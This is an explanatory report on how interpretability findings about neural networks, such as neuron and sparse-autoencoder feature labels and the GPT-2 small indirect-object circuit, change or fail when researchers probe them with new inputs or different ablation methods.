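# Revising interpretability findings when new inputs contradict them

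## What an interpretability finding claims and what data it rests on

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of learned numbers, called weights, rather than from instructions that a programmer wrote. Developers design the training, but they have to find out afterwards what the network learned. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to do this by studying the network's internal computations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field's methods and the hope behind them that people who understand how a network works can better predict and control what it does.

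In a typical finding, a researcher runs several thousand passages of text through a language model, notices that one small part of the model responds whenever a song title appears, and reports that this part detects song titles. In this report, a verdict is a stated conclusion about what a part of a model does, and the probing data are the inputs behind it. If someone later runs other passages through the same model and the part responds to things that are not song titles, or does not respond when a song title appears, researchers must withdraw, narrow or defend the verdict. The right choice depends on exactly what the first researcher claimed and on what evidence.

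### The parts of a network that researchers study

Most of this research concerns transformers, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI, has 12 layers and keeps a list of 768 numbers for each token at each layer. Researchers still favour it because studying it takes little computing power. The numbers that a network computes while it processes an input are its activations. "The sky is blue" and "the sky is grey" produce different activations at the last word, although the network's weights are the same for both. Researchers can therefore study activations only on the particular inputs that someone chose to run.

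A neuron is a single unit whose activation is one number. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose value is large whenever the token is "blue" and close to zero otherwise. Turning it up or down pushes the model's output towards or away from blue things. Researchers say that such a neuron "fires" on blue. Few neurons are this specific. Many fire on several seemingly unrelated things, so researchers often study directions, which are weighted sums of many neurons. The sum 0.8 × neuron 12 + 0.6 × neuron 305 might be large on blue things even though neither neuron tracks blue by itself. A feature is a neuron or direction that researchers take to represent something.

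To find features in bulk, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features out of many. It might turn the 768 numbers at the token "Paris" into a list of 24,576 features of which only 30 are above zero, perhaps one for capital cities and one for things French. The features have no names, so a person or another language model reads the passages on which a feature fires most strongly and writes a label for what they have in common. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that such a label is a hypothesis, which the field has often treated as a conclusion. One reason for caution is that the same procedure yields plausible labels even for directions that a researcher picks arbitrarily. According to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026),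 a label may also be unspecific, correctly predicting when its feature fires but fitting unrelated features as well.

Attention heads are the components that move information from one token to another. When a text has mentioned "Harry Potter" and then reaches "Harry" again, one kind of head attends to the token that followed the first "Harry" and raises the probability of "Potter". This head depends on another in an earlier layer, which records at each token what the previous token was. The two heads and the connection between them form a circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour.

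Researchers test such proposals by ablation, in which they replace a component's output to see what depends on it. The replacement may be the component's average output over many inputs (mean ablation) or its output on another input (resample ablation). Sharkey and colleagues describe a resample ablation that takes an activation from the run on "the capital of Italy is" and puts it into the run on "the capital of France is". If the answer moves from "Paris" towards "Rome", that activation carried information about the country. With this choice of prompts, the swap cannot show which components carry information common to both, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

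Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when the rest of the model is ablated. If the full model scores the right answer 4.0 points above the wrong one, and the circuit alone scores it 3.6 points above, the circuit's faithfulness is 90 per cent. Researchers usually report this as an average over a set of prompts. A circuit can match the full model well on average but poorly on individual prompts, as Joseph Miller and others found in tests cited by Sharkey and colleagues.

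A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property from a model's activations. For example, they could record the activations on 1,000 film reviews, half of them favourable, and train a probe to tell the favourable ones from the rest. If the probe does well on new reviews, the activations contain information about whether a review is favourable. A probe alone cannot show whether the model uses that information.

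### The parts of a verdict

All these methods end in a score, and a score is always a score on something. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, puts this in a form that covers most experiments that intervene on a model:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D,\; I \sim \Pi}\,[\,Y(X, I)\,]$$

Here X is an input from a distribution D, I is an intervention such as an ablation from a distribution Π, Y is a score between 0 and 1, and θ is the average score over both distributions. The verdict is the statement that θ reaches some threshold. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) writes the score of a circuit C in a model M as F<sub>D</sub>(M, C), where D is the dataset. An author using either notation has to name the data, but most people encounter verdicts in ordinary English, which can leave the data out.

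Take an invented feature, number 4,112 in an SAE on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. A complete verdict about it has six parts.

| Part | What it fixes | The invented feature |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the feature does | It fires on dates |
| Model version | Which weights | GPT-2 small as OpenAI released it |
| Method | How the researcher found and tested it | This SAE; a label from the 20 strongest passages |
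| Probing data | Which inputs the researcher ran | 50,000 passages of English Wikipedia |
| Metric | What the researcher counted | Share of firings that fall on a date; share of dates on which the feature fires |
| Threshold | What counts as success | 90 per cent on both |

Suppose the two shares come out at 95 and 93 per cent. The researcher may then say that the feature fires on dates in Wikipedia text. The paper's abstract shortens this to "fires on dates", and a colleague uses the feature to find dates in server logs and shop catalogues. It misses "2026-03-14" every time but fires on "12 May-flowering shrubs". It apparently responds to a number followed by the name of a month, which in an encyclopedia is nearly always a date. These inputs are counterexamples to "fires on dates", because the model does not do what that verdict predicts. They do not contradict "fires on dates in Wikipedia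 text". The experiment supported only this narrower claim, so the mistake was leaving out "in Wikipedia text".

Real findings have had omissions of this kind. Human annotators gave very different meanings to the same directions in BERT, an early Google language model, depending on which text collection the examples came from.

The probing data are the part of a finding most easily left out, but authors also overstate the claim. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compares what researchers would like to say with what their evidence supports. For an automatically written label, they would like to say that the feature corresponds to the concept in the label, but the evidence is that the label predicts when the feature fires on text that the labeller had not seen. (If that text comes from the same collection, it checks the label without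 widening the probing data.) For a circuit, they would like to say that it is a key mediator of the behaviour, but the evidence is that ablating it changes the behaviour on the prompts they ran. The paper also discusses refusal, in which a model declines a harmful request. An experimenter who changes the refusal rate by editing activations can say that the edit works under the tested conditions, but not that it will work against new jailbreaks, which are prompts that people write to get round a refusal.

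The remedy is simple in principle. Researchers should state the scope of a verdict, which is the model, inputs and method it covers. Barez and colleagues make this the first step of their evaluation protocol, together with clear criteria for success, though they admit that thresholds may have no theoretical grounding. A 90 per cent threshold is a convention, and someone who set it at 96 per cent would reject the date feature from the original Wikipedia passages alone.

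### New inputs, new methods and changed models

Three things can call a finding into question: new inputs, a new method or a changed model. This report covers only new inputs, where someone runs different data but keeps the model, method, metric and threshold the same. With a new method, the researcher keeps the inputs but changes the ablation, the metric or the SAE. With a changed model, the developer has trained the network further or replaced it.

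A changed model is the easiest case to recognise. New weights don't affect whether a finding about last year's weights is true of those weights, but the finding may not hold for the new ones. Barez and colleagues find reasonable support for the view that similar features and circuits recur across models, but much weaker support for the view that different models converge on the same internal representations. A finding about one model therefore shouldn't be assumed to hold for the next, and rerunning the original probing data on the new weights is a natural way to check.

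People often mistake a new method for new inputs, because in both cases a later experiment on the same model contradicts an earlier one. Asiaee compared a network that reads handwritten digits with a simplified version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The test copied the values of some units from another image and checked whether the two networks still gave the same answer. They agreed 98.4 per cent of the time when each unit had a one-in-ten chance of being swapped, and 55.9 per cent of the time when the chance was one in two. The images came from the same collection throughout, but a reader who saw only the two percentages might think that harder images had exposed a weakness.

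Lan and colleagues report a dispute that supports the same conclusion. Two peer-reviewed studies gave contradictory accounts of one mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right but that their experimental methods made them impossible to compare. Testing more inputs, however many, would not have resolved the dispute.

SAEs make it harder to distinguish new inputs from new methods, because they are also trained on data. Sharkey and colleagues describe work in which SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had them. A new SAE counts as a new method, because its training text determines which features exist to be labelled. New inputs are new passages run through the same model and the same SAE. When a team has changed both the inputs and the method, it can separate their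 effects by running the old method on the new inputs. If the old result survives, the new inputs alone did not cause the disagreement.

Non-stationary evaluation is evaluation in which the probing data keep changing, so researchers may have to revise a verdict. In statistics, a process is stationary if its distribution stays the same over time. The data may change because people start using the model with new languages, file formats and kinds of request, which is a form of dataset shift. They may also change because researchers look for failures. Asiaee describes it as normal practice for evaluators to watch the results come in, adjust their test sets and search for counterexamples. These two kinds of change need different statistical treatment. If researchers find 40 failures in 100 hand-picked inputs, they have shown that the verdict can fail, but not that it fails 40 per cent of the time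 in ordinary use.

### Why more of the same data does not settle it

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach other practical goals. But the evidence for a finding can cover only a small fraction of possible inputs. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10<sup>47</sup> possible strings of just ten tokens, and the model accepts strings of up to 1,024. Most of these strings are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to run.

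By the standard bound that Asiaee uses, about 740 random inputs are enough to estimate an average score to within five percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, however large the population they come from. The guarantee covers only that population. A larger random sample of Wikipedia gives a more precise estimate for Wikipedia, but it doesn't support a claim about server logs. Nobody can sample at random from "all inputs", because there is no agreed distribution to draw from and the text that people will give a model next year does not exist yet. Rare failures are also a problem, because they barely change an average but can contradict a general statement such as "fires on dates".

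Another problem would remain even with unlimited passages from one source. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes estimation error, the noise that comes from a finite sample, from non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. More data reduces estimation error, but explanations that fit the evidence equally well can still differ without limit on data nobody has examined. The date feature is an example. "Fires on dates", "fires on dates with the month spelled out" and "fires on a number before a month name" all fit the encyclopedia passages about equally well, and another million similar passages would hardly separate them. One line of a server log rules out the broadest explanation, and one line of a plant catalogue is evidence that the other two are different.

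*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that the evidence must single out the algorithm a network runs, even if there is one correct explanation regardless of which text researchers use. An explanation derived directly from the weights would depend less on the choice of inputs, and researchers have come close to one for some small networks. But as Sharkey and colleagues observe, the field works mainly from activations and pays little attention to how the weights produce them. Activations exist only for inputs that someone has run.

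## Feature explanations that change with the text used to find them

Most labels for neurons and SAE features come from running a collection of texts through the model, sorting the passages by how strongly the feature fires, and describing what the top ten or twenty have in common. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) describes the usual check, in which a language model receives the label and tries to predict where the feature fires on new text.

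The procedure loses information at every step. The corpus leaves out some kinds of text, as Wikipedia left out server logs for the date feature. Sorting then keeps only the top ten of 164,000 sentences, or 0.006 per cent of the corpus, so the reader never sees weaker firings, which may follow another pattern. Ten questions about songs may also share a grammatical form and a punctuation mark, and the reader has to guess which of these the feature responds to. The list contains only passages on which the feature fired, so the reader cannot tell how often it fails to fire when it should.

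Tian and colleagues measured that last loss using features from an SAE with about a million features, trained on Google's small model Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they showed a language model 15 passages on which it fires and asked for ten similar ones. Of 1,347 features whose labels had scored at least 0.9 on the usual check, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Bad imitations do not explain this, because human judges rated 79 per cent of the passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 per cent of genuine examples.

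Most features did well on this test, and only 6 per cent of those with good labels fell to half or below. But the researchers had already dropped about four fifths of their sample because those features fired too rarely or stopped firing when the passage was shortened, so the rate among all features could be higher.

### One neuron in several corpora

The best-known demonstration of the problem changes only the corpus. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, took Google's BERT without any further training. They represented each sentence by the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer computes for a special token at the start, and treated each number as a neuron. They then ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora:

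- 164,246 questions from the website Quora
- 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset
- 203,736 items from a random sample of English Wikipedia
- 198,085 sentences from online novels

The sentences that most strongly activate neuron 221 differ between datasets, even when the model and the sorting rule stay the same. On Quora, they ask what a song means, such as one by Eric Clapton or Johnny Cash. A researcher who saw only these might reasonably report a neuron for song titles. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences open with a date and report an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In the novels, the printed examples all show a character taking something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

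To find out whether neuron 221 was unusual, the team picked neurons at random and had two annotators look for a pattern in each set of ten top-ranked sentences. For comparison, the annotators also saw the top ten sentences for random directions and sets of ten random sentences. They knew which corpus each set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-ranked or random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
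|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Drawn at random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The annotators agreed on a pattern in only 14 per cent of the random sets, so they were not just imagining patterns everywhere. But random directions yielded patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern in the top ten is no evidence that the model uses that particular neuron to represent anything.

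The 80 per cent figure cannot show that meanings change between corpora, because the 25 results are spread over all four corpora, with five to eight in each. The evidence for change is that the team found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora, after merging descriptions that meant the same thing. A neuron with one stable meaning would ideally have one. Some of the excess may arise because annotators could record several patterns for a single set. The average is still hard to reconcile with one meaning per neuron, and examples like neuron 221 show how different the patterns can be.

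### Why the pattern depends on the corpus

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes: the corpora differ, BERT places similar sentences close together, and annotators see patterns that are not there.

An analogy with maps shows how the first two combine. The ten northernmost towns in France are all near Dunkirk, on flat land by the sea. The ten northernmost in Italy are Alpine towns where people speak German. Each list has an obvious theme because neighbouring towns resemble each other, but neither theme is what "north" means. In BERT, a neuron's direction corresponds to north, and each corpus corresponds to a country.

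There is good evidence that the corpora occupy different regions, since a simple linear classifier could tell with high accuracy which corpus a sentence came from, using only its 768 numbers. To test whether themes come from clusters, the team compared the similarities among a direction's top ten sentences with the similarities between each top sentence and its nearest neighbours anywhere in the corpus. If a theme comes from a cluster, the two sets of similarities should overlap. The overlap averaged 0.026 for directions where annotators had seen a pattern and 0.010 for the others. That difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0004), but both values are small on a scale up to 1, so clustering is probably not the whole explanation.

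The 1 per cent of Quora sentences furthest from the rest also take up 48 per cent of all top-ten places. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric, full of nested quotation marks, appears 56 times. The song questions for neuron 221 closely resemble it, so they may reflect Quora's outliers more than anything specific to that neuron. However, outliers cannot be the main cause of the effect, because it persisted when the team removed the most distant 10 per cent of sentences.

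The most generous annotator recorded 1.6 patterns per direction and the strictest recorded 0.56. Anyone reading top examples alone should expect a colleague to disagree about some of them.

The paper then distinguishes three ways a model can represent a concept. A global concept becomes more common along one direction from any starting point, just as summer days get longer the further north you go. A dataset-level concept follows a direction only within the region that one corpus occupies, just as incomes tend to rise towards the north in Italy but not in England. A local concept is a cluster with no direction, like the Flemish place names around Dunkirk.

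To look for the first two kinds, the team divided each corpus into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each group. If a token became steadily more or less common from the lowest group to the highest, they counted the neuron and token as a matching pair. By chance, 1.7 per cent of pairs would match. Between 23 and 30 per cent matched in any single corpus, but 1.9 per cent matched in all four.

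That last figure is still far above chance, since four independent corpora would all match by luck only about once in 13 million tries. BERT therefore has some global directions, but only about one in fourteen of the relationships visible in a single corpus held in all four. The tokens that matched for the most neurons were the quotation mark and everyday words such as "can", "is" and "are", which have little to do with song titles.

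These results come from one model's last layer and use one summary vector per sentence. The researchers checked two earlier layers only informally. Their advice to test an interpretation on several datasets does not depend on the exact rates.

### The same problem in image models

Image models show the effect too. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, studied a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene. They labelled its neurons twice, once with 19,733 images from the ADE20k dataset and once with 10,103 images from Pascal. Both times they used a standard method that compares the parts of an image that activate a neuron with the objects people have marked in it.

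Of 123 neurons that responded strongly to images in both ADE20k and Pascal, about half received very different labels depending on the dataset (60 in the paper's main text, 69 in its appendix). Neuron 239 was labeled a pool-table detector using ADE20k and a horse detector using Pascal. Other labels changed only in detail, such as one that went from "plant" to "potted plant".

A neuron might detect both pool tables and horses, in which case each label would be correct but incomplete. The team tested this and found that only 7 of the 69 neurons passed the method's threshold for both concepts. For the rest, at least one label seems to be wrong as a general description. The labels also fit weakly. Neuron 239 scored 0.069 for pool tables and 0.171 for horses, where 1 would be a perfect match.

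This is unsurprising because the two collections contain different kinds of images. Dogs appear in 12 per cent of Pascal images and 0.5 per cent of ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's tend to show the whole room. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probing data that resemble the model's training data. To measure the resemblance, they retrained the network's last layer on each collection to imitate the original network's answers. The retrained network matched those answers 75.7 per cent of the time with ADE20k and 63.7 per cent with Pascal, which suggests that ADE20k is the better choice but far from ideal.

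This advice differs from that of Bolukbasi and colleagues, and each suits a different purpose. Data that resemble the training set show what a neuron usually does, while several dissimilar corpora show where its label stops working. The second matters more to someone who will use the label on unfamiliar inputs.

Resampling one corpus measures sampling noise, which is worth knowing, but it doesn't show whether a different corpus would lead to a different explanation. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) test whether a label stays the same across probing datasets, but they create those datasets by drawing 100 random samples from a single one. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) similarly proposes reporting each reading of a neuron with its spread when the test inputs are redrawn. A hundred samples of Quora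 would probably all suggest that neuron 221 has something to do with songs, even if another corpus would suggest something else.

### Whether sparse autoencoders removed the problem

If each SAE feature represents one concept, as researchers hoped, its top examples should show the same concept in any corpus. Some features do behave this way. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested published SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The SAEs have 32,768 features for each of the model's 32 layers, and a language model had already labelled these features based on a large collection of text. Feature 9463 in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", activated on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and activated more strongly the more closely a sentence related to coffee.

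The feature in the title is a different one, number 30028 in layer 29, labeled "references to coffee". It fires on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". The researchers confirmed this by turning the feature down while the model completed a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral. The unaltered model wrote "coffin", while the altered one used other words such as "casket". A feature labeled as relating to Morocco turned out to fire on "mor", as in "morsel" and "morals". Another, supposedly for exposure to hazards or influential experiences, also fired on "exposure" in a passage about photography.

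Context also caused explanations to fail. A feature explained as "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" did not fire on the word "coffee" by itself but did fire on "cup of poison".

Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that these are selected examples, so they show that such mistakes are easy to find, but not how common they are. The examples are also milder than the case of neuron 221. The label "words containing coff" covers both coffee and coffins, and researchers have methods for this kind of revision. For neuron 221, Bolukbasi and colleagues offer no single description that would cover songs, dated events and objects from pockets.

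To find features for reasoning, researchers often run a model on one corpus of worked solutions and another of ordinary text, then pick the features that differ most between them. But worked solutions also contain more of certain words, such as "wait" and "let". To measure the effect of these words, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, took the top 100 features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and inserted a few of each feature's strongest tokens into text that contained no reasoning.

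Depending on the combination, between 45 and 90 per cent of the features fired significantly more after the insertion, including some with only small effects. In one middle layer of Google's Gemma 3 12B, 45 of the 100 features responded, 23 of them strongly. The team then examined 248 of the features that had not responded. For every one, a language model was able to write passages that contained no reasoning but activated the feature, and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not activate it.

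The language model had up to ten attempts to find a counterexample for each feature, so the result shows that counterexamples exist for every feature tested, but not that they are common in ordinary text. It also does not show that the models studied lack internal representations of reasoning, which, as the authors point out, could be spread over many features.

The paper also gives a mathematical reason to expect the problem. Training penalises an SAE for every feature it uses. In the paper's simplified model, this penalty subtracts a fixed amount from every component and sets anything smaller to zero. Suppose a passage of reasoning produces two signals of size 1. One comes from the word "wait" and lies along a single direction. The other comes from the reasoning itself, which people can phrase in many ways, and is spread over 100 directions at about 0.1 each. If the penalty subtracts 0.3,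 the signal for "wait" survives at 0.7, but by the paper's formula less than 0.3 per cent of the other signal's energy survives. Real SAEs are more complicated, so this shows how an SAE could favour a word over a concept, but not how often it does.

Features also vary for a reason unrelated to the test text: SAE training starts from random weights, and a different start gives partly different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30 per cent of features were shared between starts for one SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared the labels of stable features, which recur across starts, with those of unstable features, which do not. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent of labels for the unstable features and 11.3 per cent for the stable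 ones. Features like the one for "coff" may therefore be less likely to reappear, although Ronge and colleagues did not test whether theirs did.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that features become more reproducible as the SAE trains on more activations, but that good performance on other measures does not guarantee reproducibility. Even a feature that reappears every time can have the wrong label, and only new text will reveal the error.

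SAEs have therefore not removed the problem, though they may have reduced it. None of these studies repeats the BERT experiment by labelling the same SAE features separately from several corpora and counting the disagreements, so they do not measure the size of any reduction.

### Averages that hold for only part of the data

Labels describe when a feature fires. Researchers often try to support them by ablating the feature, which gives better evidence that the model uses it. But the result, like a circuit's faithfulness, is usually an average over many inputs, which can hide the same dependence on the text used.

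An informal forum post, *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, describes two cases from its author's own work. In one, a model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". An SAE feature seemed important for the whole task, but its activations showed that it was involved only when the names came in the other order, as in "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to".

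Suppose ablating such a feature lowers the model's score by 2 points on sentences with one order and has no effect on the others. With equal numbers of each, the average effect is 1 point, although no sentence shows a 1-point effect. If only a tenth of the sentences in a new dataset have that order, the average drops to 0.2 points, and the feature seems much less important although the model hasn't changed.

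In the other, more serious case, researchers added a direction to a model's activations to push its answers towards support for gun rights. Support rose smoothly on average, but it fell on a significant fraction of the examples.

The author suggests reporting the variance alongside the average, and measuring how much of the variance a suspected factor, such as name order, explains. However, anyone who tries enough factors will find one that seems to matter. The post is a short note without full results, but its arithmetic applies to any averaged effect. One commenter observes that the same weakness is well known in older methods for explaining machine-learning models.

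### Neurons tied to one next token

The strongest reply to Bolukbasi and colleagues is that some neurons have a function that does not depend on the corpus. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, studied next-token neurons, which push the model towards predicting one particular token. They identified these neurons without running any text through the model, by comparing each neuron's output weights with the vector for each token in the vocabulary. A neuron whose weights closely match the vector for "go" raises the probability of "go" whenever it fires.

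The authors argue that their approach "may avoid" the illusion because next-token neurons should behave more consistently than the neurons in the BERT study, and because the test prompts came from the Pile, a varied collection that includes code, books and academic writing. Of the 50 sets of top prompts they checked, all drew on at least two parts of the Pile, and 46 drew on three or more.

The argument from the weights is the more convincing of the two, because the match between a neuron and its token is a fact about the model that a new corpus cannot change. But the argument covers only what the neuron does to the output. To explain when the neuron fires, the authors still relied on top examples. In GPT-2 small, for instance, they found an attention head that activates the neuron for "then" in computer scripts, which a corpus of novels would be unlikely to reveal.

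The variety of the prompts is weaker evidence. A set of 20 prompts can come from several sources and still miss a pattern that dominates in one of them, and Neo and colleagues give no figure for how many sources a random set would include. They also looked only at each neuron's strongest activations, and they accept that the illusion could return if these all came from one kind of text. The reply is plausible for the neurons' effect on the next word, but a fair test of when the neurons fire would rank their activations separately in each part of the Pile, which Neo and colleagues did not do.

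## One circuit retested on new inputs, 2022 to 2026

A circuit should be harder to overturn than a feature label, because researchers test it by ablating the rest of the model as well as by reading examples. One circuit in GPT-2 small has an unusually long record of such tests. It performs indirect object identification (IOI), which means working out who receives something. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Since 2022, researchers have run this circuit on new prompts, tried other forms of ablation, and sorted the original prompts in new ways.

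### The circuit as first described

Wang, Variengien and colleagues built the prompts for *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) by filling 15 sentence templates with randomly chosen names, places and objects. Every prompt names the giver (for example, John) twice and the recipient (for example, Mary) once.

A language model gives each possible next token a raw score, or logit, before it turns the scores into probabilities. The researchers measured how far the recipient's logit exceeded the giver's. Across 100,000 prompts, the difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the recipient had the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time.

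They proposed that GPT-2 small reaches the answer in three steps:

1. Find all the names so far (John, Mary, John).
2. Remove any name that appears more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

The circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. They fall into seven types, each of which matters at one place in the sentence.

| Type of head | Number | Where it acts | What it does |
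|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "and", after the first "John" | Records that the token before was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | The second "John" | Attends to the first "John" and records its position |
| Induction | 4 | The second "John" | Finds the same position by way of "and" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | The final "to" | Reads the record at the second "John" and steers the name movers away from "John" |
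| Name mover | 3 | The final "to" | Attends to "Mary" and raises its score |
| Backup name mover | 8 | The final "to" | Does the name movers' job if someone ablates them |
| Negative name mover | 2 | The final "to" | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |

The duplicate-token and induction heads detect the repetition, the S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject, here John) remove the repeated name, and the name movers produce the output. The S-inhibition heads pass on which name was repeated and where it first appeared, and the position has the larger effect.

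To test the circuit, the team ablated every attention head outside it, and ablated the circuit's 26 heads everywhere except at the positions in the table. They left the model's other main components, its MLP layers, in place. They used mean ablation, with averages from sentences that follow the same template but contain three different names, such as Gary, Nora and Naomi. These averages preserve the information that a name belongs at a given position, but not which name it is or whether it has appeared before. The circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's lead.

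The same paper reports several weaknesses. Ablating all three name movers reduced the lead by only 5 per cent, which led the team to discover the backups. They then searched for groups of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. Removing the worst group opened a gap of 3.09 between the two, nearly as large as the original lead. The circuit was evidently still missing some components, and the team says it fails their hardest tests.

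### Naming the recipient twice

The three steps give no answer if both names appear twice. Wang and colleagues noticed this and tested the full model on prompts with an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", before John gives her something. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one on 23.4 per cent of prompts, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence named John instead, the rate was 0.4 per cent, so the errors came from repeating "Mary", not from the added length. Wang and colleagues left analysis of the circuit's behaviour on these prompts to future work.

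Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) retested the circuit on two new kinds of prompt in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their DoubleIO prompts insert "Mary was happy" after the opening clause, and their TripleIO prompts also add "Mary sat on a bench". They kept the same model, circuit and ablation method, and used 200 prompts of each kind.

| | Original prompts | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
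|---|---|---|---|
| Model's lead for the recipient | 3.484 | 2.118 | 1.227 |
| Circuit's lead | 3.119 | 2.722 | 3.174 |
| Faithfulness | 0.895 | 1.285 | 2.586 |

The circuit did about as well on the new prompts as it had before, and far better than the full model. It should have failed on them if it removed every repeated name. A faithfulness of 2.586 means that the circuit's lead is more than two and a half times the model's, which is as much a mismatch as a score well below 1.

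The ablation produces this result. The circuit includes the duplicate-token and induction heads only at the second "John", because no other name recurs in the original prompts. At every other position, the test replaces these heads' outputs with averages. In the full model, the heads also respond to the second "Mary", so the S-inhibition heads receive two repeated names to suppress. The ablation removes the signal from the second "Mary", which leaves only "John" to suppress, so "Mary" scores higher than "John".

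Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking, after S2, the standard label for the second mention of the subject. They saw it in individual heads, such as head 8.6 (head 6 in layer 8, counting from zero). In the full model, this head divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the circuit it gives "John" more than twice as much as "Mary". The problem could not have appeared on the original prompts, because they contain no second repeated name for the ablation to hide.

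The team then repeated the original search on the new prompts, checking every head in the model for an effect on the answer, and found the same 26 heads. To make the circuit match the model more closely, the team had to restore connections from the extra mentions of "Mary", 10 for DoubleIO and 20 for TripleIO, in addition to the 110 in the original circuit. Faithfulness was then 0.77 for DoubleIO and 0.79 for TripleIO.

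The authors conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. That is fair for the list of heads, but less so for the algorithm. The rule "remove any name that appears more than once" cannot explain why GPT-2 small still favours "Mary" at odds of about 8 to 1 when both names recur. Part of the explanation is that two S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, attend mostly to the second "John" even in the full model. Name order also matters, since the model does better when the recipient comes first in the sentence, and head 2.2, a previous-token head, attends mainly to whichever name came first. These findings only partly explain how the model chooses between two repeated names.

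The wording of the extra sentence may matter too. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) measured the model's accuracy at 68.4 per cent on prompts where Mary "was talking on the phone", compared with about 77 per cent in the 2022 test. The two studies may have scored answers differently, but neither figure should be treated as the model's accuracy on repeated-name prompts in general.

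### How much of the score comes from the ablation

In S2 hacking, one choice of ablation distorts the result on one kind of prompt. A few months earlier, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, had varied the ablation on the original kind of prompt. They chose the IOI circuit because it was the most studied in any language model. Although they didn't test new inputs, their work matters here because every retest on new inputs has to use some ablation.

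They changed the test in small ways that all seem reasonable. Replacing what passes along particular connections, instead of a head's whole output, raised the score substantially. Using activations from another prompt instead of average activations lowered it, and so did ablating at every token instead of only at specified ones. Some versions gave scores above 100 per cent or below 0. The original hypothesis names particular connections at particular tokens, and the version of the test that best matches it gave a median score well over 100 per cent.

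Even the order of the arithmetic changes the result. Suppose the model's leads on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average lead by the model's gives 100 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt (75 and 200) and then averaging them gives 137.5 per cent. The 2022 paper divided the averages, which gives the lower figure on IOI.

Scores varied widely between prompts under any one method. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few were in the tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the model's own lead is close to zero.

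Miller and colleagues also argue that the correct circuit for a set of prompts is defined only once the ablation is specified. Their evidence comes from a tiny network that other researchers had compiled from a known program, so its true mechanism is known. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The connection looks unnecessary if a tester swaps in activations from another input, because nothing changes, but it looks essential if the tester sets the activations to zero, because the network loses the positions.

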